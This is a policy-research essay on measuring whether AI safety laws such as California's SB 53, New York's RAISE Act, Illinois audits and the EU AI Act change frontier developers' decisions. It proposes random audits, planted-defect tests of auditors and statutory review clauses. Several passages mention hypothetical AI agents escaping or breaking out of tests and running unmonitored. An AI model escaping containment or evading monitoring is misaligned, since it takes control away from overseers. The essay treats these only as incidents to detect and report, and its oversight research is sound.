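If the new framework guided these releases, OpenAI should have assigned the tiers before each one. It may have done so and kept the results private, which would be a failure of disclosure. If it didn't assign any tiers, the framework cannot have affected the choice of safeguards. Outsiders can't tell which happened, but whether OpenAI assigned the tiers matters far more for evaluating the law than whether it published them.

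Vague wording makes these disputes hard to settle. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps such as pausing development, and do not specify who makes the final decision. An evaluator cannot apply a hoop test to such a clause, because a pause and a release would both be consistent with it. Stelling and colleagues also note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation of SB 53.

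### Enforcement to December 2026

California had announced no penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026. In February, Attorney General Rob Bonta told Reuters that he was building an AI accountability programme. His office was then investigating xAI over sexual images that its chatbot had made of people without their consent (Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026)). That investigation has little to do with catastrophic risk. When Nolan asked about GPT-5.3-Codex the same month, the office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

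California's main action so far is its 16 November lawsuit against OpenAI, which relies on older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. The state wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

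The California Attorney General chose older laws even though the accusation, that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies, is close to what SB 53 prohibits. This is possibly because a claim under SB 53 would require the Attorney General to identify a duty in the published framework and show that OpenAI broke it, while the older laws cover misleading statements and dangerous conduct more generally. The Attorney General might still use a breach of SB 53 in the case, because California's unfair competition law also covers unlawful business practices.

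A law can affect companies without any penalties being imposed, so the lack of fines in SB 53's first 11 months is only weak evidence that it had no effect. OpenAI's behaviour after February is somewhat more informative. The Midas Project had publicly accused the company of breaking its framework, so if OpenAI feared a fine, it had a strong reason to follow its next framework exactly. Yet it published three sets of model documents without the promised tiers. Either it didn't expect a penalty, or it believed that its other assessments were enough.

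If the state wins, later decisions will be even harder to attribute to SB 53, because a developer that tightens its containment in 2027 could be responding to the law or to the risk of a nuisance claim.

### Why the record flatters frameworks

Companies write most of the record of their deployment decisions and choose which reasons to give. A company that wants to avoid stricter laws has an incentive to say that its framework worked, so statements against its interest deserve more weight. For example, OpenAI's admission that its wording was ambiguous is more credible than its statement that it was confident of complying, because the admission helped its critics.

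Restraint is also easier to detect than its absence, because cancelling a model makes headlines, while a company that ignores a worrying test result may tell nobody. Suppose developers make 50 release decisions in a year and a rule changes five of them. Developers announce four of those five, and outsiders discover only one of the other 45. An evaluator who studied the five decisions known to the public would conclude that the rule changed 80 percent of decisions, when it changed 10 percent.

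This bias affects the table above, which includes only cases in which a company held back. A better sample would start from a complete list of releases, such as every model that has led Epoch AI's index, and ask the same questions about each. Even that would miss models that companies never released or announced. Companies may also hold back without saying so. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking and self-replication without publishing the results. Outsiders would not know if those tests had ever changed a release.

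The hardest bias to remove arises when a company writes its framework around what it already intends to do. If managers plan to add a filter in June, they can publish a policy in May that requires one. The filter will then match the policy perfectly, even though the policy didn't cause it. A company can also loosen a clause shortly before it would become inconvenient. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* accuses Anthropic of weakening its commitments around the launch of Opus 4. To detect either practice, an evaluator needs dated drafts of the framework and the product plans from the same months.

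The clearest sign that a framework affects a company's decisions is that the company gives up something it wanted in order to follow it. GPT-6.1 Astra could therefore become a much better case than it is now. The evidence would be nearly conclusive if a document showed that OpenAI expected large profits from the model and had no successor ready, but still stopped because a clause required it.

### Records that would settle the matter

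Evaluators mainly need to know what the company planned before it applied the rule. Suppose a developer's records show this sequence:

1. On 1 March the product team plans to release a model on 1 April with ordinary filters.
2. On 10 March testers report that the model has crossed a capability threshold.
3. On 12 March a safety committee names the clause that applies and rejects the team's request for an exception.
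4. On 15 March the team moves the release to May and adds stronger filters.

These entries would show that the clause changed both the date and the safeguards. Another document could alter that conclusion. If the head of engineering had written on 28 February that the company's servers would not be ready until May, the clause would explain the filters but not the delay.

Most developers already produce records like these, so the problem is keeping them and letting someone independent read them. If OpenAI kept dated copies of the dissent reports and vetoes in its proposed safety cases, an evaluator could see who had objected and whether the objection changed the plan. The records would also have to include discussions with lawyers, investors and major customers, because the rival explanations would appear there. Lawyers' advice is usually confidential, so some of that evidence may be unavailable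 to evaluators.

California's lawsuit may be the first chance to obtain such documents. According to the California Attorney General, before the case OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Messages to outsiders are poor evidence of why managers made a decision. A court can order a company to produce internal messages, although the parties might settle first or the documents might remain sealed. From 2028, the Illinois auditors could ask for such documents without a lawsuit, and check both whether the developer had followed its framework and whether the framework had changed any release.

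The EU's voluntary code of practice for the largest models also creates useful records. Zhang and colleagues explain that it asks developers to define risk tiers by measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that no current model has reached, and to estimate when they will go beyond their highest tier. A company that sets its rules before a model exists will find it harder to fit them to a decision it has already made about that model.

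China requires providers of public generative AI services that could influence public opinion to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. These rules mostly address content rather than catastrophes. But if an official refuses a model and the company changes it before reapplying, the file will contain the original version, the objection and the change. HSE's notes to offshore operators recorded similar information.

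## Comparison groups, random audits and other designs

Tracing a decision through a company's records can show that a rule mattered in one case. To estimate the rule's average effect, an evaluator needs a comparison group of similar companies, models or audits that the rule did not affect. With no catastrophes to compare, an evaluator could compare intermediate outcomes, such as how often safeguards fail.

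Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 created a comparison group by accident. *Beyond Code* (2025) uses the ban to study how access to ChatGPT affects software developers' work, by comparing developers in Italy with developers in France or Portugal. The method is called difference-in-differences:

effect = change in the affected group − change in the comparison group

Suppose output fell by 10 percent in Italy during the ban and by 4 percent in France. The ban would account for about 6 percentage points of Italy's drop, since the other 4 would probably have happened anyway. This assumes that output would have followed the same trend in both countries without the ban, and that the ban did not affect developers in France.

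### Laws with different starting dates

The EU, California, New York and Illinois start enforcing their AI duties at different times, which looks like a good opportunity for researchers to use the places that haven't started yet as a comparison group for those that have. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) did this with programmers at one company who started using AI tools in different months. It measured how each programmer's output changed after they started, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same in those months. It compared changes in output rather than levels because the early users had already been far more productive before they had the tools.

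Researchers can also use the method on state AI laws if the people the laws regulate operate in only one state. Candidates for governor, for example, campaign only in their own state. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) examines whether candidates used less AI-generated material after their state regulated it. It compares them with candidates in the same state before the law and with candidates in other states in the same year.

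AI developers sell the same models everywhere. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says companies are unlikely to maintain different safety practices in different states. Suppose California's law leads a company to improve its filters for all its customers, and the share of harmful requests that get through falls from 20 to 10 percent in both California and Texas. An evaluator who compared the change in California with the change in Texas would find no difference and conclude that the law had no effect, although it halved the share in both states.

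Comparing companies instead of places doesn't solve the problem. The three state laws use the same size thresholds, so when New York's law takes effect in 2027, the large developers it covers will already be under California's. A Chinese developer with no American or European customers might be under none of these laws, but its customers, competitors and government would also be different.

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) worry that regulators lose a chance to learn when they make rules too uniform between countries. New York did something similar within the United States when it amended its law to match California's. However, uniform rules are easier for developers to follow, and different rules would teach researchers little if every developer followed the strictest one everywhere.

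The method could still work for duties that a company performs separately in each state. For example, New York will give developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California normally gives them 15 days. If a company reported the same incidents to New York within three days and to California after two weeks, the deadlines would be the obvious explanation. That would show that the law affects when companies report incidents, but not whether it affects safety.

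### Companies just above and below a threshold

Suppose a school gives free tutoring to pupils who score below 50 in a test. Pupils who scored 49 and 51 are probably very similar, so if the tutored ones do better the next year, the tutoring is the likely reason. Comparing cases just on either side of a cutoff is called regression discontinuity:

effect = average outcome just inside the rule − average outcome just outside it

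The method needs many cases near the line, and it assumes that people cannot choose which side they fall on. If parents could get free tutoring by telling their children to drop a few marks, the pupils at 49 would have more determined parents than the pupils at 51.

Researchers could try to compare companies just above and just below SB 53's thresholds of 10^26 computing operations and $500 million in annual revenue. Brookings estimated that only about five to eight companies fell under the law. The best known of them earn far more than $500 million, so there may be no companies just above the revenue threshold. If evaluators widened the range to include more companies, they would be comparing some of the world's largest firms with start-ups.

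Developers also choose how much computing power to use. Brookings reports that some observers expect companies to stay just below 10^26 operations, or to structure their business to keep revenue below the legal threshold. Models just below the computing threshold would then come disproportionately from the companies most eager to avoid regulation. If those companies were also less careful about safety, evaluators comparing models on either side of the threshold would attribute to the law a difference that existed before it.

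Avoidance would at least be evidence that the law affects what companies do. Suppose 12 new models are close to the threshold, and 10 of them are just below it. If each model were equally likely to land on either side, the chance of 10 or more landing below would be only about 2 percent. But larger models are rarer anyway, so an evaluator would need to check whether the same pattern existed before the law.

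Some developers already use thresholds to argue that a law doesn't apply to them. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) found, for example, a developer on Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models, who claimed that a model was exempt from the EU's general-purpose rules because its training took less than 10^23 operations. That figure comes from non-binding guidance, and the Act's own definition of a general-purpose model has no computing threshold.

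### How few companies are too few

Suppose researchers do find three regulated developers and three similar unregulated ones. Hired attackers need 40, 35 and 30 hours to get past the regulated companies' safeguards, and 20, 15 and 10 hours to get past the others'. Every regulated company's safeguards take longer to break than any unregulated company's.

A permutation test calculates how often chance alone would produce such a result. There are 20 ways to choose three companies out of six, and only one of them puts the three best results in the regulated group. If the rule made no difference and the regulated companies had been chosen at random, the chance of this result would be 1 in 20, which is the smallest p-value the test could give here.

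| Regulated and unregulated companies | Ways to divide them | Smallest possible one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 7 | 8 | 0.125 |
| 3 and 3 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 4 and 4 | 70 | 0.014 |
| 5 and 5 | 252 | 0.004 |

These are the best possible cases. With three companies on each side, the p-value would double to 0.10 if one regulated company had lasted 20 hours and one unregulated company had lasted 30.

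Testing each company 100 times would measure its safeguards more precisely, but the comparison would still include only six companies. Even a very small p-value would not show that the rule caused any difference in safeguards, because lawmakers do not choose companies at random. They regulate the largest developers, which can also afford the largest security teams.

### The closest study of SB 53

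A limited search of research papers up to early December 2026 found no study that estimates the causal effect of an AI law on frontier developers. One may exist elsewhere, for example among economists' working papers. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), the closest study found, examines whether companies tell the public what they changed when they revise their frameworks.

Zhu collected the public versions of 12 companies' frameworks and traced 710 commitments from one version to the next. He called a change silent if someone reading only the company's account of the revision would not learn that that specific commitment had changed, and in which direction. For instance, one version of Google DeepMind's framework had a danger threshold that gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of AI research as an example. The next version mentioned only an acceleration from "historical rates", while the company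 described the thresholds as "sharpened" in its announcement.

Companies had published some account of eight of the revisions. Those eight contained 392 material changes, and companies were silent about 64 percent of them. The figure falls to 30 percent if a change counts as silent only when the account doesn't mention that type of commitment at all. Across all the revisions he traced, three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Companies were silent about 70 percent of those changes, compared with 52 percent of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

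Since SB 53 requires a published justification for material changes to a framework, Zhu also compared revisions before and after the law took effect.

| | Before SB 53 | After SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Revisions with a published account | 3 | 5 |
| Silent changes | 92 of 153 (60 percent) | 160 of 239 (67 percent) |

Zhu makes no causal claim, and the data would not support one. If each revision counts equally, the silent share averaged 63 percent before the law and 68 percent after it. Of the 56 ways to divide the eight revisions into groups of three and five, 16 would produce a rise at least that large, so p is about 0.29. The two groups also contain different companies, with only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appearing in both. Anthropic's silent share rose from 56 to 67 percent, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75 to 48 percent.

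The comparison leaves out xAI because the company published no account of any of its revisions, so the 67 percent figure omits what may be the least transparent company. Zhu counted 44 material changes in one of those revisions, between December 2025 and June 2026. xAI did not necessarily break the law by publishing no account of these changes, because SB 53 never defines a "material modification" and Zhu's definition applies to individual commitments rather than to the framework as a whole.

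SB 53 requires companies to explain why they changed a framework, but not to list every change. A company could therefore obey the law without mentioning most of its changes, so the lack of improvement is weak evidence against the law. If California adopted Zhu's proposal to require a full list, the share of changes that companies didn't mention would directly measure compliance. The coding would need to be more reliable, however, because language models helped with the first round and did all the reliability checks, and no second person coded the changes independently.

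Mojica-Hanke and her co-authors provide weaker evidence about the EU's law. They searched more than 4.2 million descriptions of models, datasets and applications on Hugging Face, and found that only 1,394, or 0.033 percent, mentioned the AI Act in a relevant way. They had no earlier period or unregulated platform for comparison, and a developer can comply with a law without naming it. Their best evidence of the Act's effect is a single message about Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two older image generators that were not frontier models. Their owner said it had withdrawn them partly to get ahead of the Act's requirements, but it was also tidying up its range of models and might have withdrawn them anyway.

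### Random inspections in other fields

Regulated companies differ from unregulated ones, but a regulator can solve this problem by using a lottery to choose which companies to regulate. The two groups should then be alike on average, including in ways nobody has thought to measure.

California's workplace safety inspectors chose some workplaces at random for inspection. This allowed *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) to compare 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4 percent relative to the comparison group (95 percent confidence interval 2.1 to 17.7 percent), and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent.

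A much larger study by the same three researchers found a smaller effect. It followed 13,251 dangerous workplaces in a lottery that the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration used to decide which ones to inspect. According to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, serious injuries fell by 3 percent among the workplaces the lottery selected (p = 0.07). Inspectors never reached about 20 percent of the selected workplaces, and they later visited 24 percent of the others, which would have made the two groups more alike. Since a lottery among more than 13,000 dangerous workplaces gave only a borderline result for injuries that happen often, no lottery among a few AI companies could measure an effect on catastrophes.

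An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat is a better model for AI because it tested the auditing itself. Factories there had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. The rules included safeguards such as certification for auditors, a limit of three years in a row with the same factory, and penalties for false reports. But the price of an audit was often less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors were presumably making up their results.

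*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment, run with the state regulator, that tested an auditing reform on 473 factories. Half of the factories, selected at random, could no longer choose their auditor. A central fund paid their auditors a fixed fee, and independent engineers repeated a random 20 percent of the measurements without warning. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

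Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the limit. Auditors were 80 percent less likely to make such a false report under the new system. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants.

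Duflo and her co-authors introduced every part of the reform at once, so they cannot say which part mattered most, which is a problem for a state that wants to copy only one. The result is still a warning for Illinois, where developers will pay for their own audits from 2028. Even an auditor with no financial stake in the developer has a reason to be lenient if it hopes to be hired again. Brundage and colleagues want rules that stop AI companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and research into other ways of paying for audits.

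### Random audits of AI deployments

A regulator could run a similar experiment on AI deployments, including models that companies use only internally. It would pick 40 deployments at random and inspect 20 of them in depth straight away. Six months later, a second team that didn't know which ones had been inspected would examine all 40 for serious deficiencies, such as an agent whose actions nobody monitored. Without this second inspection, nobody would know about the deficiencies in the other 20.

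Suppose early inspection cuts the share of deployments with a serious deficiency from 40 to 10 percent. That is a very large effect, but the experiment could easily miss it:

- A significant result at the usual 5 percent level needs an observed difference of about 27 percentage points.
- The true difference is 30 points, with a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6/20 + 0.1 × 0.9/20), or about 13 points.
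- The chance that the observed difference exceeds 27 points is therefore about 60 percent.

This calculation uses a normal approximation, which overstates the chance of detecting the effect in such small groups. With Fisher's exact test, the chance is about 50 percent. Even if the results matched the true rates exactly, with eight deficient deployments in one group and two in the other, the exact test would give p = 0.065. By the normal approximation, an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect would require about 32 deployments in each group.

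A more serious difficulty is that all 40 deployments would come from a handful of companies. If inspectors found weak monitoring in one deployment, a sensible company would fix it in all of its deployments, including those in the comparison group. The experiment would then underestimate the benefit of inspections. The regulator could avoid this by inspecting whole companies in a random order and using those still waiting as the comparison group. But with eight companies, each group would contain only four at the halfway point, and even the best possible result could not give a p-value below 0.014.

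Random audits would be valuable even without a comparison group, because they would show how common deficiencies are, which the few publicly known cases cannot. If inspectors found serious deficiencies in 8 of 20 deployments drawn at random, the best estimate for all deployments would be 40 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 19 to 64 percent. This estimate would be imprecise but unbiased, and repeating the audits every year with the same checklist would show large changes.

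To audit deployments at random, the regulator would need a complete list of them, and a company could leave out an embarrassing internal project. The regulator would also need legal access to each company's systems. The Illinois audits will come closest to this design. They cover every large developer, so a lottery couldn't determine which companies are audited, but it could determine which deployments the auditor examines most closely.

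### Planted defects

An audit is useful only if the auditor would notice a problem. In Gujarat, engineers checked this by measuring the pollution again. Nobody has an equivalent instrument for a developer's safety documents, but researchers can plant mistakes in the documents to see whether auditors find them, just as an assessor can hide vulnerabilities in a system to test a team of attackers. Duflo and her co-authors mention a similar theoretical proposal by the economist Rahman, in which an employer secretly changes something and checks whether the person paid to monitor it reports the change.

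For AI, researchers could prepare a realistic set of documents with ten planted defects. A test report might describe an older version of the model, for example, or a log might show that staff left a serious alert unread for a week. If an auditor found seven of the ten, the estimated detection rate would be 70 percent, with a confidence interval of about 35 to 93 percent.

Researchers could use the same documents to compare different rules for audits, randomly giving half the auditors full access and the other half redacted copies. Suppose each group has ten auditors, each auditor's documents contain ten defects, and auditors find 70 percent of the defects with full access and 50 percent without it. If all the results were independent, the experiment would have about an 83 percent chance of detecting the difference. In practice some auditors are better than others, so one auditor's ten results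 are not independent. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, the chance falls to about 55 percent. Adding auditors would make up for this, and it's much easier to recruit 20 more auditors than to find 20 more frontier developers.

The set should also include documents without planted defects, to identify auditors who object to everything. Ideally, the auditors wouldn't know they were being tested, since people check more carefully when they expect a trick. A developer could agree to insert a false log entry into a real audit, as long as somebody revealed it before the auditor signed the final report.

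The main assumption is that real defects are about as easy to find as planted ones. Researchers can plant only mistakes they have thought of, and a catastrophe may come from one they haven't. Carpenter and Ezell give an example from banking, where regulators' stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A low score would therefore be a strong reason to distrust an auditor, but a high score would be only moderately reassuring.

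Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies, that could withdraw an auditing firm's accreditation. Judging a firm by whether it finds planted defects would be fairer than waiting for a disaster at a company it had approved.

### Forecasts with and without a rule

Researchers can also ask experts to estimate the risk of a catastrophe with and without a rule. If an expert says 2 percent over ten years with the rule and 4 percent without it, the expert thinks the rule halves the risk. This method is cheap and doesn't require access to a developer's records. It is also the only design here that can address the question people care about most, which is whether the rule makes a catastrophe less likely.

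Researchers who ask experts how likely a catastrophe is with and without a strict law need to word the question carefully. Lawmakers may pass the law because a new model has just done serious damage, so an expert might reasonably think a catastrophe is more likely if the law passes, even if the law reduces the risk. To isolate the law's effect, researchers could ask the experts to imagine that the legislature decided by tossing a coin.

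Scoring the answers is harder. A common method is the Brier score:

score = (forecast − outcome)²

Forecasters can estimate the probability of a catastrophe with and without a rule, but only one of the two forecasts can be scored, because the rule will either exist or not. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. For a rare event, a single score provides little evidence of how accurate the forecast was. After ten years without a catastrophe, a forecast of 2 percent for that period would score 0.0004 and a forecast of 4 percent would score 0.0016, but that outcome was very likely under either forecast.

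Forecasters could instead predict the results of an experiment that randomly assigns some deployments to early inspection. Their forecasts for inspected and uninspected deployments could then both be scored. Suppose one forecaster gives a 30 percent chance of a serious deficiency in an inspected deployment and 60 percent in an uninspected one, while a sceptic gives 45 percent for both. If the inspected deployment is sound and the uninspected one is deficient, the first forecaster's average score is 0.125 and the sceptic's is 0.2525 (lower is better). The difference on one pair could be luck, but 20 pairs would begin to show which forecaster better understood the effect of inspections.

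Experts who did well on these questions would deserve somewhat more trust when they make judgments about catastrophes, although no score can show how closely the two skills are related.

### Why drug trials are a poor model

Several people have proposed an AI regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which does not let a company sell a new drug until trials support it. Carpenter and Ezell call this approval regulation, in which a company must test its product and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. This approach seems to offer evidence that AI evaluators lack, because drug trials randomly assign patients to treatments and measure the outcome before the drug goes on sale.

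Researchers can combine results from thousands of people in a drug trial because the drug is the same molecule for every patient. AI models are much less stable, since a customer can train one further or connect it to new tools, and either may change how dangerous it is. A trial of the original model would not show whether the modified version was safe, and the regulator might never learn that version existed.

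Drug regulators also know most of what can go wrong. Many drugs strain the liver, so researchers have decades of data on how often that happens and how badly. With AI, people may be able to list possible disasters but not estimate their probabilities, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. The list may also omit the worst outcome. Carpenter and Ezell think the lack of well-established indicators of catastrophic risk may be the most important obstacle to an FDA for AI.

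Researchers also could not keep the treated and untreated groups apart. In a drug trial, one patient's pill does not affect a patient on the placebo, but a pathogen designed with AI would spread to people who had never used the model. A failed AI model is also more dangerous than a failed drug, because somebody could steal the model and use it even if it was never released. A regulator might therefore have to approve a model's training as well as its sale.

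Approval doesn't guarantee good evidence, even in medicine. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, the makers had completed 26 of the 85 further studies they had promised.

These objections do not apply to every randomised trial involving AI. The biology trial by Hong and colleagues worked because it measured how much AI helped novices in a laboratory, and one participant's success did not affect another's. It could not have measured the effect of a law on the chance of an attack.

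Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out an FDA for AI. American drug law began in 1906 with powers to remove products already on sale. It added review before sale in the 1930s and proof of effectiveness in 1962, as scientists developed better trials. Lighter AI laws could similarly help regulators learn what to measure. But Carpenter and Ezell admit that the worst risks might arrive before regulators have learned this.

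### Which designs to try first

The table ranks the designs by how easily researchers could use them for frontier AI and by how strong the evidence would be.

| Design | Feasibility | Strength of evidence | What it could establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audits | 3rd | 1st | How common deficiencies are, and whether inspections reduce them |
| Planted defects | 2nd | 2nd | How many known flaws auditors find, and which audit rules help |
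| Thresholds | 5th | 3rd | Whether companies keep models or revenue just below the line |
| Staggered laws | 4th | 4th | Whether duties specific to one state change what companies do there |
| Conditional forecasts | 1st | 5th | What experts believe about the effect on catastrophes |

The middle of the ranking is debatable. Staggered laws would rank higher if companies began to offer different models or safeguards in different places. The table omits a drug-style trial of a rule's effect on catastrophes because nobody could run one.

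Testing auditors with planted defects is the best place to start, because researchers could begin before the first Illinois audits, without waiting for a new law or a large developer's permission. They could also use the results to correct estimates from random audits. If auditors find only 70 percent of serious planted defects, and random audits find serious deficiencies in 20 percent of deployments, the true figure is probably closer to 0.20/0.70, or 29 percent.

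## Review, reporting and sunset clauses in AI laws

Evaluators need some evidence that will probably exist only if a law requires somebody to collect it, such as inspections from before a duty began or a complete list of a company's deployments. Legislators can put that requirement in the safety law itself. A reporting clause requires companies or officials to supply information at set times, a review clause requires somebody to examine the law by a set date, and a sunset clause ends the law on a set date unless legislators renew it.

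### What SB 53 will reveal about itself

SB 53 has reporting and review clauses but no sunset clause. It requires three annual reports, each first due on 1 January 2027. The Office of Emergency Services reports on critical safety incidents, the attorney general on whistleblowers' reports, and the Department of Technology on whether the law's definitions need updating. The incident report's entry in California's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, gives no end date.

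None of the three agencies has to find out whether the law reduced the risk of a catastrophe. The incident and whistleblower reports must be anonymised and aggregated, which is difficult with so few developers. If the Office of Emergency Services described one incident in which an agent escaped from a test, most readers could guess the company. The office may therefore publish little more than a count of incidents. There is no earlier count to compare it with, because nobody was filing these reports before the law.

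California could also stop receiving some incident reports. Under the text in AGORA, the office may designate a federal law or guidance document with equivalent or stricter standards for incident reporting. Developers can then comply with California's reporting rules by following the federal ones, even if those don't require them to report to the state. If three of six developers switched in 2028, California's count could halve even if the number of incidents stayed the same. The yearly report would need to state how many developers still report to California.

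Large developers' confidential summaries of the risks from using their own models internally are probably more useful than the incident counts. Developers send these summaries to the office every three months or on another "reasonable" schedule they choose, and the office must restrict access to staff with a specific need to see them. Those staff could compare each summary with what happened afterwards. For example, if a company's agents broke out of a test in July, staff could check whether its spring summary mentioned that weakness. Ten such comparisons would give officials some idea of how well developers understand their own risks. But SB 53 doesn't require the office to make the comparisons or to publish anything about the summaries.

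A developer that redacts a published document must keep the unredacted information for five years. An evaluator with a legal right to see that information could check whether developers had hidden bad results, but a review in 2032 would be too late for some documents from 2026.

The Department of Technology's review has the clearest question, which is whether the definitions of a frontier model and its developers still cover the right models and companies. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* lists the factors the department must consider, including thresholds in federal and international rules, the views of academics, companies and others, and how simply people can tell whether the law applies. Ideally, developers should be able to tell before they start training, and outsiders should be able to verify the answer.

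These considerations conflict. A company can plan how much computing power it will use, but it can't know how good a model will be at hacking until after training, so the preference for early answers favours a computing threshold over one based on dangerous capabilities. But outsiders can't easily verify whether a model meets a computing threshold, because they often have to guess how much computing power the company used. They could more easily test a released model's capabilities. The department can only recommend changes to the definitions, and the legislature would have to make them.

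### New York, Illinois and the EU

New York's RAISE Act will produce incident reports and, every two years, disclosure statements. The statements show who owns each large developer but not whether its models are safe. When Governor Kathy Hochul announced the law in December 2025, she said a new office in the Department of Financial Services would assess large developers and issue yearly reports. The office's work could be more useful than the statements for evaluating the law if it uses the same measures every year.

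The Illinois audits will produce better evidence about compliance, but mostly compliance with frameworks that the developers wrote. Suppose a company keeps 70 percent of its 40 commitments in 2028, then deletes half of them and keeps 95 percent of the remaining 20 in 2029. Its compliance rate has improved, but it keeps 19 commitments instead of 28. Anyone who uses the audits to judge the law therefore also needs to record what the companies promised.

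Article 112 of the EU AI Act has the most elaborate review duties. The dates here come from the original 2024 text, which the EU amended in 2026. By 2 August 2028, the European Commission must judge whether its AI Office, which supervises the largest models, has enough powers and resources. A separate report due the same day must cover the staffing of national authorities, fines, technical standards and the number of companies entering the market. By 2 August 2029, and every four years afterwards, the Commission must publish an evaluation of the whole Act and, where appropriate, propose amendments.

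Most of these questions are about how officials and companies carry out the Act. An office needs staff to enforce the Act, but even a well-staffed one could be enforcing ineffective rules. Article 112 requires the Commission to consider AI's effects on health, safety and fundamental rights when it proposes changes, but it doesn't specify an indicator of catastrophic risk or a result that would count as failure. The Commission proposed the Act and enforces part of it, so it will be evaluating its own work. Four years is also a long interval for a technology that changes this fast.

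| Provision | Who reviews or reports | When | Data | Question | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, internal-use summaries | Large developers, to the Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The developer's own assessments | How risky is internal use? | No set response |
| SB 53, incident report | Office of Emergency Services | Yearly from 1 January 2027 | Incidents it has reviewed | What did developers and the public report? | Goes to the governor and legislature |
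| SB 53, whistleblower report | Attorney general | Yearly from 1 January 2027 | Employees' reports | What did employees report? | Goes to the governor and legislature |
| SB 53, definitions | Department of Technology | Yearly, first by 1 January 2027 | Research, standards and outside opinions | Do the definitions still fit the frontier? | Recommendations to the legislature |
| RAISE Act, disclosure statement | Large developers, to the state | Every two years | Owners, addresses and contacts | Who is operating in New York? | No operating without a current statement |
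| Illinois SB 315, audit | Independent auditor, paid by the developer | Yearly from 1 January 2028 | Unredacted company material | Did the developer substantially comply? | A finding about that developer |
| EU AI Act, Article 112 | European Commission | By 2 August 2029, then every four years (2024 text) | Information from member states and EU bodies | How well is the Act working, and does enforcement need a new agency? | Public report; amendments where appropriate |
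| British offshore rules of 2015 | HSE | Within five years | Surveys, interviews, workshops and official data | Did the rules meet their aims, and could lighter ones do so? | Keep or change the rules |

### Britain's reviews of its offshore rules

Britain has already tried reviewing major accident rules by a legal deadline. It replaced its 1992 offshore safety case regulations in 2005, and replaced the 2005 regulations in 2015 for every installation now operating. The Health and Safety Executive had to review the 2005 and 2015 regulations by July 2020 and establish whether they had achieved their objectives.

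*Post Implementation Review (PIR) of The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive)* (Burger, 2019) sets out HSE's evidence on the 2015 rules. To judge whether the safety case regime was meeting its aim of reducing the risks from major accident hazards, HSE asked companies, safety representatives and its own inspectors whether a safety case was the most effective way to control those hazards. Among those who answered, 20 of 21 respondents to the company survey, 12 of 14 safety representatives and 13 of 14 inspectors agreed. HSE concluded that the regime had achieved its objective "of being the most effective way" to control the hazards.

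A regime can be the best one the respondents know of without having reduced the risk much, or at all, so the survey didn't answer the original question. The respondents also weren't neutral, since the inspectors worked for the regulator and the industry had helped design the system and was used to it. If approval this high were 95 percent likely when the regime worked and 80 percent likely when it didn't (invented figures), the survey would raise an evaluator's confidence that the regime worked only from 50 to 54 percent.

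The samples were small too. Of the 72 companies that had moved to the new rules, about 18 could be identified in the survey. Trade associations had passed the survey link on to their members. A panel of HSE inspectors helped design the surveys and interpret the answers, and some inspectors also answered them. Only one company respondent disagreed that safety cases were the most effective method, and called the safety case a document "that few people read." Burger gave this response little weight, partly because nobody else had made the same point. But in later discussions companies complained that some safety cases had grown to more than 1,000 pages, which put workers off reading them.

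Opinions were more informative when HSE asked about a specific change. Only 6 of 21 company respondents agreed that the 2015 rules had further improved offshore safety and environmental protection, while 8 disagreed. Ten of the 14 inspectors agreed. People who had praised safety cases in general were evidently willing to criticise the 2015 rules.

The review was strongest on costs, because officials had forecast them. They had expected 386 installations to move to the new rules at a total cost of about £66 million, or £171,000 each. Only 320 moved, at a total cost of about £43 million, or £134,000 each. About half of the £23 million difference came from fewer installations moving and half from the lower cost per installation. If officials had also forecast safety improvements in equally specific numbers, the reviewers could have checked those too.

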